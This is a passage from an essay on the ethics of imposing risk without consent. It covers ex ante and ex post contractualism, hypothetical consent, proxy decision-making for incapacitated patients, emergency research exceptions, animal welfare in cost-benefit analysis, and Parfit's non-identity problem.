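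Suppose full health has a utility of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. For one child, Ann, Vaccine 2 has an expected utility of 9.99 and Vaccine 1 has a utility of 8. Someone who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2, and the same is true of each of the other children. If Vaccine 2 fails, the doctors can tell Ann's parents that they did what was best for her on the evidence they had. They could not say this to the parents of a child whom they knew Vaccine 3 would not save. Frick therefore prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, although about a thousand children die under either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3.

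An ex post contractualist would choose Vaccine 1, because some child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and that child has a stronger complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg. But nearly every large public project leads to at least one death. James argues in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) that allowing objections based on actual outcomes makes most public policy hard to justify, while considering only expected outcomes makes it unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis.

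Rüger attacks Frick's view with a small change to Vaccine 3. In the new version, the doctors have tested all the children and know that 1,000 have a gene that makes the vaccine useless, but they have lost the names in a computer failure. Each child again has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving, so the vaccine is permissible on Frick's view. If a technician recovers the file, the vaccine becomes impermissible on that view, although the same children would die either way.

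In another of Rüger's examples, a villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, one weaker than the rest. You must let him shoot either at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, whose glass would crack and disfigure the people inside, leaving each with a utility of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, then under contractualism you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected utility of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should then let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make that difference, and this objection seems right.

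Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, attributes the problem to a hidden conflict of interest. When exactly ten inhabitants carry a gene that makes a vaccine fatal, what is good for them is bad for everyone else, even if nobody knows who they are. The thousand-person example contains the same conflict. If Dora learns that she is safe, everyone else's risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999. If the risks were independent, her news would not change anyone else's risk, and there would be a 37 percent chance of no victim. Ossenkopp proposes a version of the ex ante view that takes account of such links between people's fates. The difference between linked and independent risks is real, but it seems too small to matter much among a million children, where independent risks also make hundreds of deaths practically certain.

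A planner who needs unanimity also has a reason not to find out who will lose. If the thousand people agree on Monday and the test results are due on Tuesday, the planner can preserve the agreement by cancelling the test. Frick allows doctors to go ahead without a test that would cost too much, but that doesn't excuse them for refusing a cheap one.

Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that the ex ante view also cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If "this was in your interest when we chose it" fully answers the victim's complaint, there is nothing left to compensate. Yet in the thousand-person example, full compensation would cost each person only 5. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live with.

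### Choosing as one would with full information

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) argues that ex ante Pareto can conflict with rationality. Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both one of two medicines. The equal medicine leaves both boys with considerably impaired sight. The risky medicine leaves one boy with perfect sight and the other with a severe impairment, and each boy is equally likely to get perfect sight.

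| | If Adam is lucky | If Bill is lucky | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

Ex ante Pareto favours the risky medicine. But suppose Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worst off. If she knew which of Adam and Bill would be lucky, she would choose the equal medicine for the other's sake. She already knows that she would choose it with full information, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve hold that she should choose it now. Their principle is that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way even when you don't know which state is actual.

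Teresa might defend the risky medicine by pointing out that a guardian looking after either boy's interests alone would choose it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardians agree only because they lack full information. Teresa wants to know what is actually good for each boy, and she can infer that one of two fully informed guardians would object.

The principle does not settle the choice when only one person is at stake. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would choose the risky medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the equal one if she knew he would not, so she could reasonably take the gamble for him. The argument also depends on her concern for the worst off. A utilitarian prefers a total of 1.65 to a total of 1.6 whether or not he knows which boy will be lucky, so he faces no conflict.

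In the thousand-person example, the principle requires a planner to treat the unknown victim as she would treat Dora. She may accept the gamble if she would knowingly take 5,000 from Dora to give everyone 10, and must refuse it otherwise. Frick's defenders can answer that once Dora is identified, she has a complaint that nobody had before, so a ranking made with full information is a poor guide to what is right without it. This answer seems weak when the planner already knows that somebody will have that complaint.

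The principle is weaker when people choose a risk for themselves. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve made Adam and Bill children partly so that respect for autonomy would not complicate the example. If a thousand informed adults vote for the gamble, a planner who stops them overrides all of them to protect one.

Doctors and officials face such choices in practice. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force judged that, for each woman in her forties, the expected harms of routine mammograms slightly outweighed the expected benefits, and it recommended against them. Routine screening would have helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who were likely to end up among the worst off. (Each woman could still decide for herself, which Adam and Bill could not.)

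### How descriptions change the verdict

Anna Mahtani's *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* raises a difficulty about what a person's prospects are. In its example, a doctor called Penelope is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine that both need. Her receptionist says that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones will be late. Penelope doesn't know which woman has which surname and thinks both possibilities equally likely. A whole dose gives a patient 10 units of welfare, half a dose gives 4 and no dose gives 0.

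| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dose to the first to arrive | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Half a dose each | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If Penelope thinks of her two patients by their first names, giving the whole dose to whoever arrives first improves both women's prospects. But if she thinks of them by their surnames, it improves one woman's prospects and worsens the other's, even though the women and her information are the same in both cases.

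Restricting the principle to ordinary names doesn't help, because "Alice" and "Ms Smith" are both ordinary names. New names are also easy to make. If a coin has rolled under the sofa, Penelope can use "Frank" for Chris if the coin shows heads and for Dom if it shows tails. Mahtani objects that declaring one set of names the right one is itself a moral choice, and the principle was attractive because it seemed to require none.

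Mahtani considers two ways to complete the definition. One counts a policy as an improvement if it improves everyone's prospects under at least one way of naming them. This almost always amounts to maximising total welfare. Suppose six people get 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Penelope can use the roll of a die to define six new names, each equally likely to refer to any of the six people. Under these names, everyone has an expected welfare of 2, and any policy with a larger total gives all six a higher expected welfare. Harsanyi reached a similar result by asking which policy a person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone.

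Mahtani prefers to require that a policy improve prospects under every way of naming people. The thousand-person policy then fails, because "the victim" also names somebody, and that person expects to lose 4,990. Vaccine 2 also fails when compared with Vaccine 1, because "the first child in alphabetical order whom the vaccine fails" almost certainly refers to a child who will die. This requirement treats known and unknown victims alike, but very few risky policies can meet it in a large population.

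### Agreement based on different beliefs

All thousand people in the example agree about the odds. People can also agree to a policy because they disagree about the odds, as they do when they bet. In an example from *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014), Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel a year from now, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They bet a dollar on it. Each expects to gain about 33 cents, so the bet is a strict improvement ex ante. But it produces nothing, and one of them will lose a dollar.

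Ann and Bill's beliefs about oil can't both be right, whereas neither is mistaken if she swaps a banana for his apple because she prefers apples and he prefers bananas. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs spurious unanimity. Mongin (2017) defines it as unanimity without unanimous reasons and holds that it gives a social observer no reason to follow the shared preference.

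Requiring people to have the same beliefs before their agreement counts would be too strict. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks the chance of success is 90 percent but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30 percent, but he can afford the risk and puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. By his estimate, he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would still want the deal if they agreed that the chance was 30 percent, or that it was 90 percent, so the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement.

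The no-betting condition of Gilboa and colleagues separates the two cases. A change passes if

- everyone affected prefers it, given their own beliefs, and
- there is at least one set of probabilities such that, if everyone held it, they would all still prefer the change.

Agnes and Barry's deal passes the test, but Ann and Bill's bet fails. Ann gains only if the chance of expensive oil is above one half, and Bill gains only if it is below one half.

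The thousand-person policy passes too, since everyone already accepts the same odds. If the victim's loss rises to 15,000 and each person optimistically puts their own risk at 1 in 2,000, each expects to gain 10 − 7.50 = 2.50. They all agree, although the group is certain to lose 5,000. Under shared beliefs, the thousand people's probabilities of being the victim must add up to 1, so at least one person has a risk of 1 in 1,000 or more and expects to lose at least 5. The condition therefore rejects the policy.

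The probabilities that justify a change may be ones that nobody believes. Suppose that in a joint project Ann gains 6 and Bill loses 4 if oil is expensive, and the reverse happens if it is cheap. If Ann puts the chance of expensive oil at 90 percent and Bill puts it at 10, both want the project. It passes the original condition because both would also want it at 50 percent, even though each thinks the other is making a mistake. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, propose a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the change under each person's beliefs. The project fails that test, and Agnes and Barry's deal passes it. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that even the original condition may exclude reasonable trades between people who don't assign exact probabilities.

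Anyone acting for both Ann and Bill, such as a trustee or an AI, has to decide whether to give them the bet they both want.

### Posner on compensation in advance

In these examples people have a chance to agree, but courts apply rules to millions of people without asking them. In 1980 Posner argued that people who lose under an efficient rule have often consented to it, because they were compensated in advance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has no complaint, as long as nobody cheated or forced her. Similarly, he argued, business owners' profits include a premium for the risk that a competitor will make something better.

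Posner applied the idea of advance consent to road accidents. Under strict liability, drivers pay for any harm they cause, while under a negligence rule they pay only if they were careless. Suppose insurance against both lawsuits and injuries costs each driver 120 a year under strict liability and 100 under negligence. Every driver would choose the negligence rule beforehand. A driver later hurt by a careful one gets nothing from him, but she has saved 20 a year, and Posner concluded that she had in effect consented to the loss.

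People who bear a risk are sometimes compensated for it in advance. If everyone knew when Cora bought her house that she had a 1 in 10 chance of losing 60 to a road, she may have paid 6 less for the house. If nobody thought of the road until later, she paid full price and was not compensated. Likewise, a pedestrian who buys no car insurance is not compensated when drivers' premiums fall.

In the same year, Coleman objected that Posner had confused compensation with consent. If a stranger takes Cora's car and leaves twice its value in cash on her doorstep, he has compensated her, but she hasn't agreed to sell. The lottery ticket seems different only because the loser bought it. If a neighbour had secretly used the loser's money to buy her the same ticket, she would have had the same chance of winning without consenting to the gamble. For the same reason, the argument that gains and losses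 even out over many policies could show at most that people end up better off, not that they agreed.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a related objection, that agreeing may have been in someone's interest even though she never agreed. In an example he had given in the 1970s, a man who doesn't know that his painting is valuable would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

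Posner's best reply is that nobody can collect the express consent of millions of people to each rule of accident law, so courts must ask what people would have agreed to. That is a fair practical reason for acting without consent, but it means that expected benefit, rather than consent, justifies the rule. Posner's argument then depends on the ex ante Pareto principle and faces all its difficulties about unknown victims.

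### When hypothetical consent matters

Dworkin thought that imagined agreements could still point to other reasons. Suppose card players discover partway through a hand that the pack is one card short. They would all have agreed beforehand to abandon such a hand. On his account, they should abandon it because that is fair, and the agreement they never made adds nothing to that reason.

Whether people would consent also depends on the conditions in which we imagine asking them. Dora would accept the thousand-person policy if she didn't know who would lose, and refuse it if she did. Anyone who appeals to her hypothetical consent must explain why the answer she would give without that knowledge matters more, and their argument will depend mostly on that explanation.

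In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can matter in its own right, depending on why consent matters in the particular case. Sometimes consent matters because a person should have the final say over some part of her life, which Enoch calls sovereignty, and then only her actual consent is enough. At other times it matters because her life should reflect her deepest commitments, which he calls non-alienation. Her hypothetical consent is then relevant, as long as she would have given it because of those commitments.

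Suppose Cora has campaigned for years for a faster route to the hospital, and the council must decide about the road while she is at sea and out of reach. If she would accept the noise for the sake of the ambulances, building the road fits the life she has chosen. If she would agree only because she was too tired to argue, her hypothetical consent gives the council no such reason. And if the council can reach her by telephone, it should ask her, because whether to put up with the noise for the sake of her cause is still her decision. (Doctors who treat an unconscious patient rely on similar reasoning.)

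On this account, it matters why Dora would have agreed to the policy before the test. If she would have agreed only because the odds were good, her hypothetical consent counts for little once she knows the loss is hers. It would count for more if she believed, both before and after seeing the result, that neighbours should share the risks of common projects.

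## People alive now who cannot be asked

The council cannot ask Cora about the road while she is at sea, but she has a view and could give it if someone reached her, whereas the baby next door has no view to give. To apply all the criteria, the council needs to know what each person prefers and how strongly, and it must give each person a way to refuse and a way to receive payment. The reason it cannot ask someone determines which of these it lacks.

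| | Preference | Preference strength | Way to refuse | Way to receive payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Missing, beyond food and comfort | Missing | Missing | Money held until she grows up |
| Unconscious patient | Formed earlier, perhaps not about this choice | Rarely known | Missing, unless she left instructions | Money, if she recovers |
| Animal | Shown by what it chooses | Shown by effort | Missing, unless it can get away | Food, space or shelter |
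| Known person out of reach | Exists, but the council doesn't know it | Exists, but the council doesn't know it | Missing until she returns | Money held for her |
| Person nobody can identify yet | Exists, but nobody knows whose to ask about | Exists, but nobody can measure it | Missing, unless everyone can opt out | Money, once someone identifies her |

Animals can show some of their preferences through behavior. Researchers have measured how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest, and her effort indicates how much she wants it, much as Ana's money does. But a hen can reveal preferences only about things she has experienced, so no experiment with doors could show whether she would accept an injection now to avoid a disease later.

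The thousand people in the earlier example could all vote before anyone knew that Dora would lose. The people who will need a trauma helicopter next year are harder to ask, because they are scattered among millions who won't.

### Three substitutes for an answer

Suppose Ruth, who is 78, is unconscious with pneumonia, and her doctors must decide whether to put her on a breathing machine.

1. They look for an earlier instruction. If they find one, they check whether Ruth understood what she was deciding and whether she had this kind of case in mind.
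2. If there is no clear instruction, they ask a proxy, such as her son, what Ruth would choose. He should answer from what he knows of her values, even if he would choose differently for himself or for her.
3. If nobody knows her well enough, they judge her best interests by comparing her chances of survival, her likely pain and how well she could live afterwards.

*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a national survey in which US physicians largely agreed that a proxy should put what the patient would have wanted ahead of what the proxy thinks is best for her. The paper also treats prediction as a fallback for when the patient left no instructions.

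Only the instruction is Ruth's own decision, so only it can count as a refusal. A Jehovah's Witness who carries a card refusing blood has foreseen the case in which a transfusion would save her life, and her doctors should respect the card. The son's prediction is an estimate of Ruth's preference, which the Pareto criterion depends on. A best-interests judgment replaces that preference with someone else's view of what is good for her. It is the only substitute available for an infant, whereas Cora's friends could at least predict what she would say about the road.

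The substitutes for a person's consent can conflict. Suppose Ruth wrote ten years ago that she never wanted a breathing machine, because she had watched her husband spend months on one. She now needs one for about four days and will probably recover. Her statement rules it out, but her son thinks she would accept it, and he is probably right about what she meant.

Instructions also fail to reach the people who need them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study at several hospitals in which patients' stated wishes about end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 percent of the time.

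### How accurately proxies predict

An unconscious patient cannot say whether her son has correctly guessed what treatment she would want, so researchers test proxies on hypothetical cases. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation if they could no longer decide for themselves, and their proxies separately predicted their answers. The proxies were right 68 percent of the time.

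Proxies who are right 68 percent of the time do better than a coin toss, but their judgments are a weak basis for claiming that nobody loses. If a hospital policy affected ten unconscious patients, and each proxy independently had a 68 percent chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 2 percent of the time.

Even 68 percent may overstate the proxies' skill, because they can often be right by giving the answer that almost everyone gives. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 pairs who considered what to do after a stroke. The questions included whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and whether she would join a randomised trial or simply take the drug.

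| | Drug or no treatment | Trial or drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who chose the less common answer | 5 | 43 |
| Of those, how many their proxies predicted correctly | 1 | 9 |
| Correct predictions among all 200 | 192 | 148 |
| Correct if every proxy had given the commoner answer | 195 | 157 |

On both questions, a stranger who knew only what most patients wanted would have done better than the patients' proxies. The proxies did worst for patients with unusual wishes, who most need someone to speak for them.

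Evidence is mixed on whether talking beforehand makes proxies more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 percent increase in accuracy. The review of 16 studies found no significant improvement, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that such talks seem only to make proxies less likely to answer that they don't know. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, proxies drew confidence from earlier conversations. Proxies who become more confident without becoming more accurate may be harder to correct.

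The same investigation suggests that some errors arise because proxies and patients have different attitudes to risk. A son may know that his mother dreads disability and still accept risky surgery that she would refuse. Other proxies choose what they think is best for the patient rather than trying to predict what the patient would choose. In one study of mostly white, educated American women, 78 percent of proxies gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

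Some researchers have proposed algorithms that predict what a patient would choose. Of the 26 experienced proxies interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 liked the idea, but a common view was that proxies should decide how to use the prediction. The other five said they went by the patient's best interests, so a better prediction would not have helped them.

### Emergency research without consent

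US rules for emergency research rely on a judgment of the patients' interests and, where researchers can reach one in time, on a proxy. Doctors who want to test a treatment for massive bleeding cannot get consent from people who are bleeding to death. In 1996, FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created what the agency called a narrow exception. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, an ethics committee can approve a trial without everyone's consent if, among other conditions:

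- The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need the trial to find out what works.
- The patients are too ill to consent, treatment cannot wait for their legal representatives, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify beforehand who will need it.
- Taking part may benefit the patients directly, and the risks are reasonable given their condition and the standard treatment.
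- Researchers could not practicably carry out the trial otherwise.

The identification requirement matters because a planner can sometimes keep people's agreement by not finding out who will lose. Under this requirement, researchers who could reasonably identify likely patients in advance cannot use the exception.

Researchers must still try to reach a legal representative while there is time for the treatment to work. If they can't reach one, they must try, where feasible, to ask another family member whether they object. That relative can keep the patient out of the trial but cannot consent for her. Researchers must tell the patient about the trial as soon as they can, and she may leave it without penalty.

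They must also consult representatives of the communities from which patients will come, and publish the plans beforehand and the results afterwards. The regulation sets no level of approval that a trial must reach. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) collected surveys from 27 trials, with 42,448 respondents. Only 58.4 percent approved of such research in principle, although 73.0 percent approved of their own enrolment. Approval was lower in groups with more African American or male respondents, and African Americans and men made up a smaller share of survey respondents than of trial participants. The participants, who bore the risk, may therefore have been less willing than the respondents.

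PAMPer, one trial under the exception, tested whether air ambulance crews should give plasma, the liquid part of blood, to badly injured patients on the way to hospital. Among 501 patients, 23.2 percent of those assigned to plasma died within 30 days, compared with 33.0 percent of those who received standard care. But if the patients had shared the views in Feldman's surveys, about 135 of the 501 would not have approved of being enrolled.

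The patients who received standard care lost no treatment by being in the trial, and the others received one that earlier evidence supported, though such evidence can mislead. In an earlier trial under the same exception, about 13 percent of patients assigned to a blood substitute called PolyHeme died within a month, compared with about 10 percent of the other patients, though chance could explain the difference. People could refuse in advance by wearing a special bracelet, which helped only those who had heard of the trial.

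Few researchers have gone back to ask the people they enrolled. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) telephoned PAMPer patients and their proxies for *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, because nobody had done so in a trial about severe bleeding. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* reports a later survey from INCEPTION, a Dutch trial of a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs during cardiac arrest. The trial did not run under the US rule. Of 32 survivors and relatives who replied, 26 supported enrolling people without prior consent. Most of the questionnaires went to people who had already signed forms for follow-up research, so the sample probably leaned toward approval.

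Attitudes also depend on what researchers do. Under deferred consent, they enrol a patient first and later ask her permission to continue. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* found that acceptance ranged from 50 to 95.6 percent even among studies that reported favourable views. In one small American study, heart attack patients opposed deferred consent for trials of procedures but were more willing to accept it for trials of approved drugs.

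### Gold from the sky

The US exception covers only people who are already in danger. In 1999 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin defended a principle that would explain this limit. She imagined a rich man, Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, though they don't need more money. He can deliver it only by dropping gold cubes from a plane. He takes care to miss everyone, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky keeps the gold and admits he is better off overall, though he isn't sure he would have agreed beforehand.

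If every islander gets gold and prefers the result, the flight is a strict improvement and the gold more than compensates Unlucky, but Shiffrin thought Wealthy had still wronged him. A rescuer may break an unconscious woman's arm to save her from drowning, but not to give her a supernormal memory. The rescue prevents a greater harm, whereas the memory is what Shiffrin called a pure benefit, one that neither removes nor prevents harm.

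Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, turns this into the general principle that one may knowingly do non-trivial harm to someone without her consent only in order to spare her a greater harm. The principle depends on Shiffrin's view that harms are bad conditions in themselves, such as pain, injury or disability. On a view that compares outcomes, Wealthy did not harm Unlucky overall, because the gold benefited Unlucky more than the injury to his arm set him back.

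One reply is that most people think parents may make teenagers stay in and study, partly so that they can go to a good college and earn more, even though this imposes a burden for the sake of a benefit. Singh answers that the size of the harm matters, and an evening indoors is a much smaller harm than a broken arm. This is fair, but it means that benefits can justify small burdens, so someone still has to decide how large a burden is too large.

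A harder case is an operation that would let a deaf baby hear. Shiffrin counts disabilities as harms, so her principle allows it. Many deaf people deny that deafness is a harm, and if they are right, the operation offers only a benefit and the principle forbids it. Parents who disagree about the operation would have to settle what counts as a harm before they could apply the principle.

The story may also owe some of its force to the islanders being adults who run their own lives. Suppose a baby's guardian could accept a broken arm that heals in six weeks in return for a fund that would support her for life. Accepting seems much less clearly wrong than dropping the gold, although the baby consents no more than Unlucky did. Guardians have to make trade-offs for a baby, while Wealthy had no business making one for Unlucky. Shiffrin's principle is therefore more convincing for people who could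 have answered for themselves than for those who never could. (Philosophers have argued about it mainly because of what it implies for having children. There, Magnusson (2026), in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, finds the usual replies less persuasive than they look.)

### Counting animals' own welfare

Cost-benefit analysts have usually counted a hen's welfare only to the extent that humans would pay to improve it. Leitzel and Shaikh, in *The economic standing of animals*, call this a lack of standing, meaning the hen's own preference for better conditions does not enter the calculation.

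What humans would pay can be a poor guide to how animals fare. Buyers may pay extra for eggs from small farms because they mistakenly believe that hens always live better there. When governments put out rabies vaccine for foxes to protect people, pets and livestock, analysts leave out the benefit to the foxes because nobody is paying for it.

*Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) reviews ways of including animals' own perspective. One recent method adapts the quality-adjusted life year, a measure in which 1 stands for a year in full health.

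1. Analysts score the improvement on a scale where 1 is a year of a hen's life at its best. Say the larger cage adds 0.25.
2. They convert this to the human scale. A simple version uses the number of neurons in the forebrain, about 61 million in a chicken and 21 billion in a human, which gives a ratio of 0.0029. The improvement is then worth 0.25 × 0.0029 = 0.000725 of a healthy human year.
3. They multiply by a money value for a healthy human year. At $580,000, the larger cage is worth $420.50 per hen per year.

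Suppose a hen lays 25 dozen eggs a year, buyers would pay 60 cents more per dozen for eggs from hens in the larger cages, and the cages cost $20 per hen per year.

| | What buyers would pay | Hen's own welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $15 | $420.50 |
| Cost | $20 | $20 |
| Net | −$5 | +$400.50 |

The second step is the most uncertain. Mental capacities don't rise in proportion to the number of neurons, and nobody knows how much a hen's best year is worth compared with a person's. But the larger cages would pass unless the true ratio were more than 21 times smaller than 0.0029. If it were fifty times smaller, the benefit would be $8.41 and the cages would fail. Adding the buyers' $15 to the direct value wouldn't safely solve this, because buyers who pay out of concern for hens may be paying for the same improvement that the direct method already counts.

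An analyst who counts a hen's welfare directly is making a best-interests judgment as a proxy from another species. Researchers could compare proxies' predictions with what patients said, but a hen cannot tell an analyst whether a figure of 0.25 was right. Her choices between cages are the closest available check, and they provide much more evidence about the first step than about the second.

The direct method can include hens in a Kaldor-Hicks test, but the test is harder to defend when the losers are hens. Its defenders can tell Cora that taxes may make up for her loss, or that she will gain from the next policy. No tax system compensates hens, though, and a hen in a small cage may die before the next policy takes effect.

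Compensation for animals has to be in kind and has to reach the animals that the policy makes worse off. If the town's road cuts toads off from the pond where they breed, a tunnel under the road can restore their route. A new pond across town would not compensate those toads, because it would help different ones.

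## People who do not yet exist

The new pond would help different toads from those that lost their route. Long-lasting policies raise a similar problem for people, because a policy can change who is born.

Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm. If a couple had conceived a month later, they would almost certainly have had a different child. The council's road affects when people get home from work, whom they meet and where they settle. Within a few generations, most of the town's residents may be people who would not have existed without the road.

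The Pareto criterion compares each person's utility in one outcome with their utility in the other. Someone who exists only if the council builds the road has no utility level in the outcome without it, so it is unclear what it would mean for the road to leave her better or worse off.

### Parfit's choice between depletion and conservation

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* retells, a community must choose between depleting and conserving its resources. If it depletes them, life is slightly better for the next two centuries than it would be under conservation, and then much worse for a long time. The invented numbers below give the quality of a typical life, where anything above 0 is worth living.

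| | Depletion | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 102 | 100 |
| People born in the next 200 years | 102 | 100 |
| People born later | 40 | 100 |

Suppose Mira is born 300 years from now under depletion, with a life at 40. Under conservation she would never have been born, and somebody else would have had a life at 100. Since Mira's life is worth living, depletion doesn't seem to be worse for her, and the same is true of everyone else in the bottom row. People alive now gain and apparently nobody is made worse off, so depletion looks like a Pareto improvement.

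Most people still think depletion is wrong. Parfit's non-identity problem is the conflict between that judgment and the idea that a bad act must be bad for someone. Conservation doesn't benefit any particular person in the distant future either, because it leads to different people being born, who live better than those born under depletion would have.

The argument depends on the later lives being worth living. If depletion led to lives of unrelieved pain, many philosophers would say that it harmed the people who lived them, even if those people would not have existed without it.

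### Responses to the non-identity problem

One response, defended by the philosopher David Boonin, is to accept that depletion wrongs no one in the future. This keeps the Pareto criterion intact, but it makes the morality of depletion depend on when people are conceived. If the same people would exist under both policies, depletion would leave each later person 60 worse off and would be a serious wrong, and it is hard to believe that this wrong disappears because couples conceived at different times.

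Another response is to compare whoever fills each position under each policy. "The people living in 300 years" are then worse off under depletion, even if they are different people from those who would have lived under conservation, just as a town's mayor can be taller this year than last because somebody else now has the job. Governments reason this way when they promise the next generation a higher standard of living. But the result can depend on how the planner describes the positions, as it did when Penelope's patients were described as Alice and Belinda or as Ms Smith and Ms Jones. If the policies lead to populations of different sizes, some positions are also empty in one outcome. Mira also still has no reason, for her own sake, to wish the community had conserved.

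The planner can also judge outcomes impersonally, by how much welfare they contain, whoever has it. Conservation is then clearly better. But if the planner adds up welfare, 1,001 billion people at 1 are better than 10 billion people at 100, because the totals are 1,001 billion and 1,000 billion. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. Averaging welfare avoids it, but if everyone alive is at −100, adding people at −90 raises the average, even though it only adds misery.

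The impersonal response most convincingly explains what is wrong with depletion. But it requires interpersonal comparisons, which the Pareto criterion was meant to avoid, and a decision about how much an additional life is worth.

### Efficiency when the population can change

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a country's birth rate is too high or too low. Golosov, Jones and Tertilt propose two extensions of Pareto efficiency in *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (2007).

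- An outcome is A-efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone who is alive in both outcomes better off and nobody who is alive in both worse off.
- An outcome is P-efficient if no feasible alternative makes at least one potential person better off and no potential person worse off. Potential people include the unborn, so the analyst must give the unborn a utility.

An earlier working paper with the same title (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2004) gives an example with only two feasible policies. We can call the people Ida and Jon and suppose that each person's utility equals their consumption.

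| | Ida | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| One-person policy | 1 | Not born |
| Two-person policy | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only Ida is alive in both outcomes, and she prefers the one-person policy, so the two-person policy is not A-efficient. If an unborn person has a utility of 0, moving from the two-person policy to the one-person policy would lower Jon's utility by 0.5, and moving the other way would lower Ida's by 0.5, so both policies are P-efficient.

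If the analyst sets the utility of the unborn at 0.6, Jon gains by not being born, and the two-person policy is no longer P-efficient either. Golosov and colleagues leave the choice of number to whoever uses P-efficiency.

In Parfit's case, the A-comparison ranks depletion above conservation because it includes only the people alive in both outcomes, and they gain from depletion. The P-comparison with a utility of 0 for the unborn doesn't rank the two policies, because Mira would lose 40 if the community conserved and someone else would lose 100 if it did not. So neither comparison ranks conservation above depletion.

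The P-comparison also cannot show that a population is too large if existing is better than not existing for everyone and the unborn are indifferent to what happens to the living, because any outcome with fewer people would then leave somebody worse off. The A-comparison has the opposite fault of ignoring how newcomers live. Suppose Ida and Jon each have 1, and Kay could be born, work mostly for them and keep only 0.1. If this raises Ida and Jon to 1.2 each, the A-comparison counts it as an improvement. In the model in *Efficiency and endogenous fertility* (Pérez-Nievas, Conde-Ruiz and Giménez, 2019), A-efficiency requires the youngest members of every family to devote most of their income to the interests of the family's founder.

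The A-comparison can also go round in a circle.

| | Ida | Jon | Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 2 | 1 | Not born |
| Second outcome | Not born | 2 | 1 |
| Third outcome | 1 | Not born | 2 |

Only Jon is alive in both the first and second outcomes, and he prefers the second. Only Kay is alive in both the second and third, and she prefers the third. Only Ida is alive in both the third and first, and she prefers the first. Each step counts as an improvement, so no outcome is A-efficient, even though every outcome contains one person at 2 and one at 1. In *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, the philosopher John Broome (2024) rejects person-by-person notions of improvement partly because they can be cyclical in this way.

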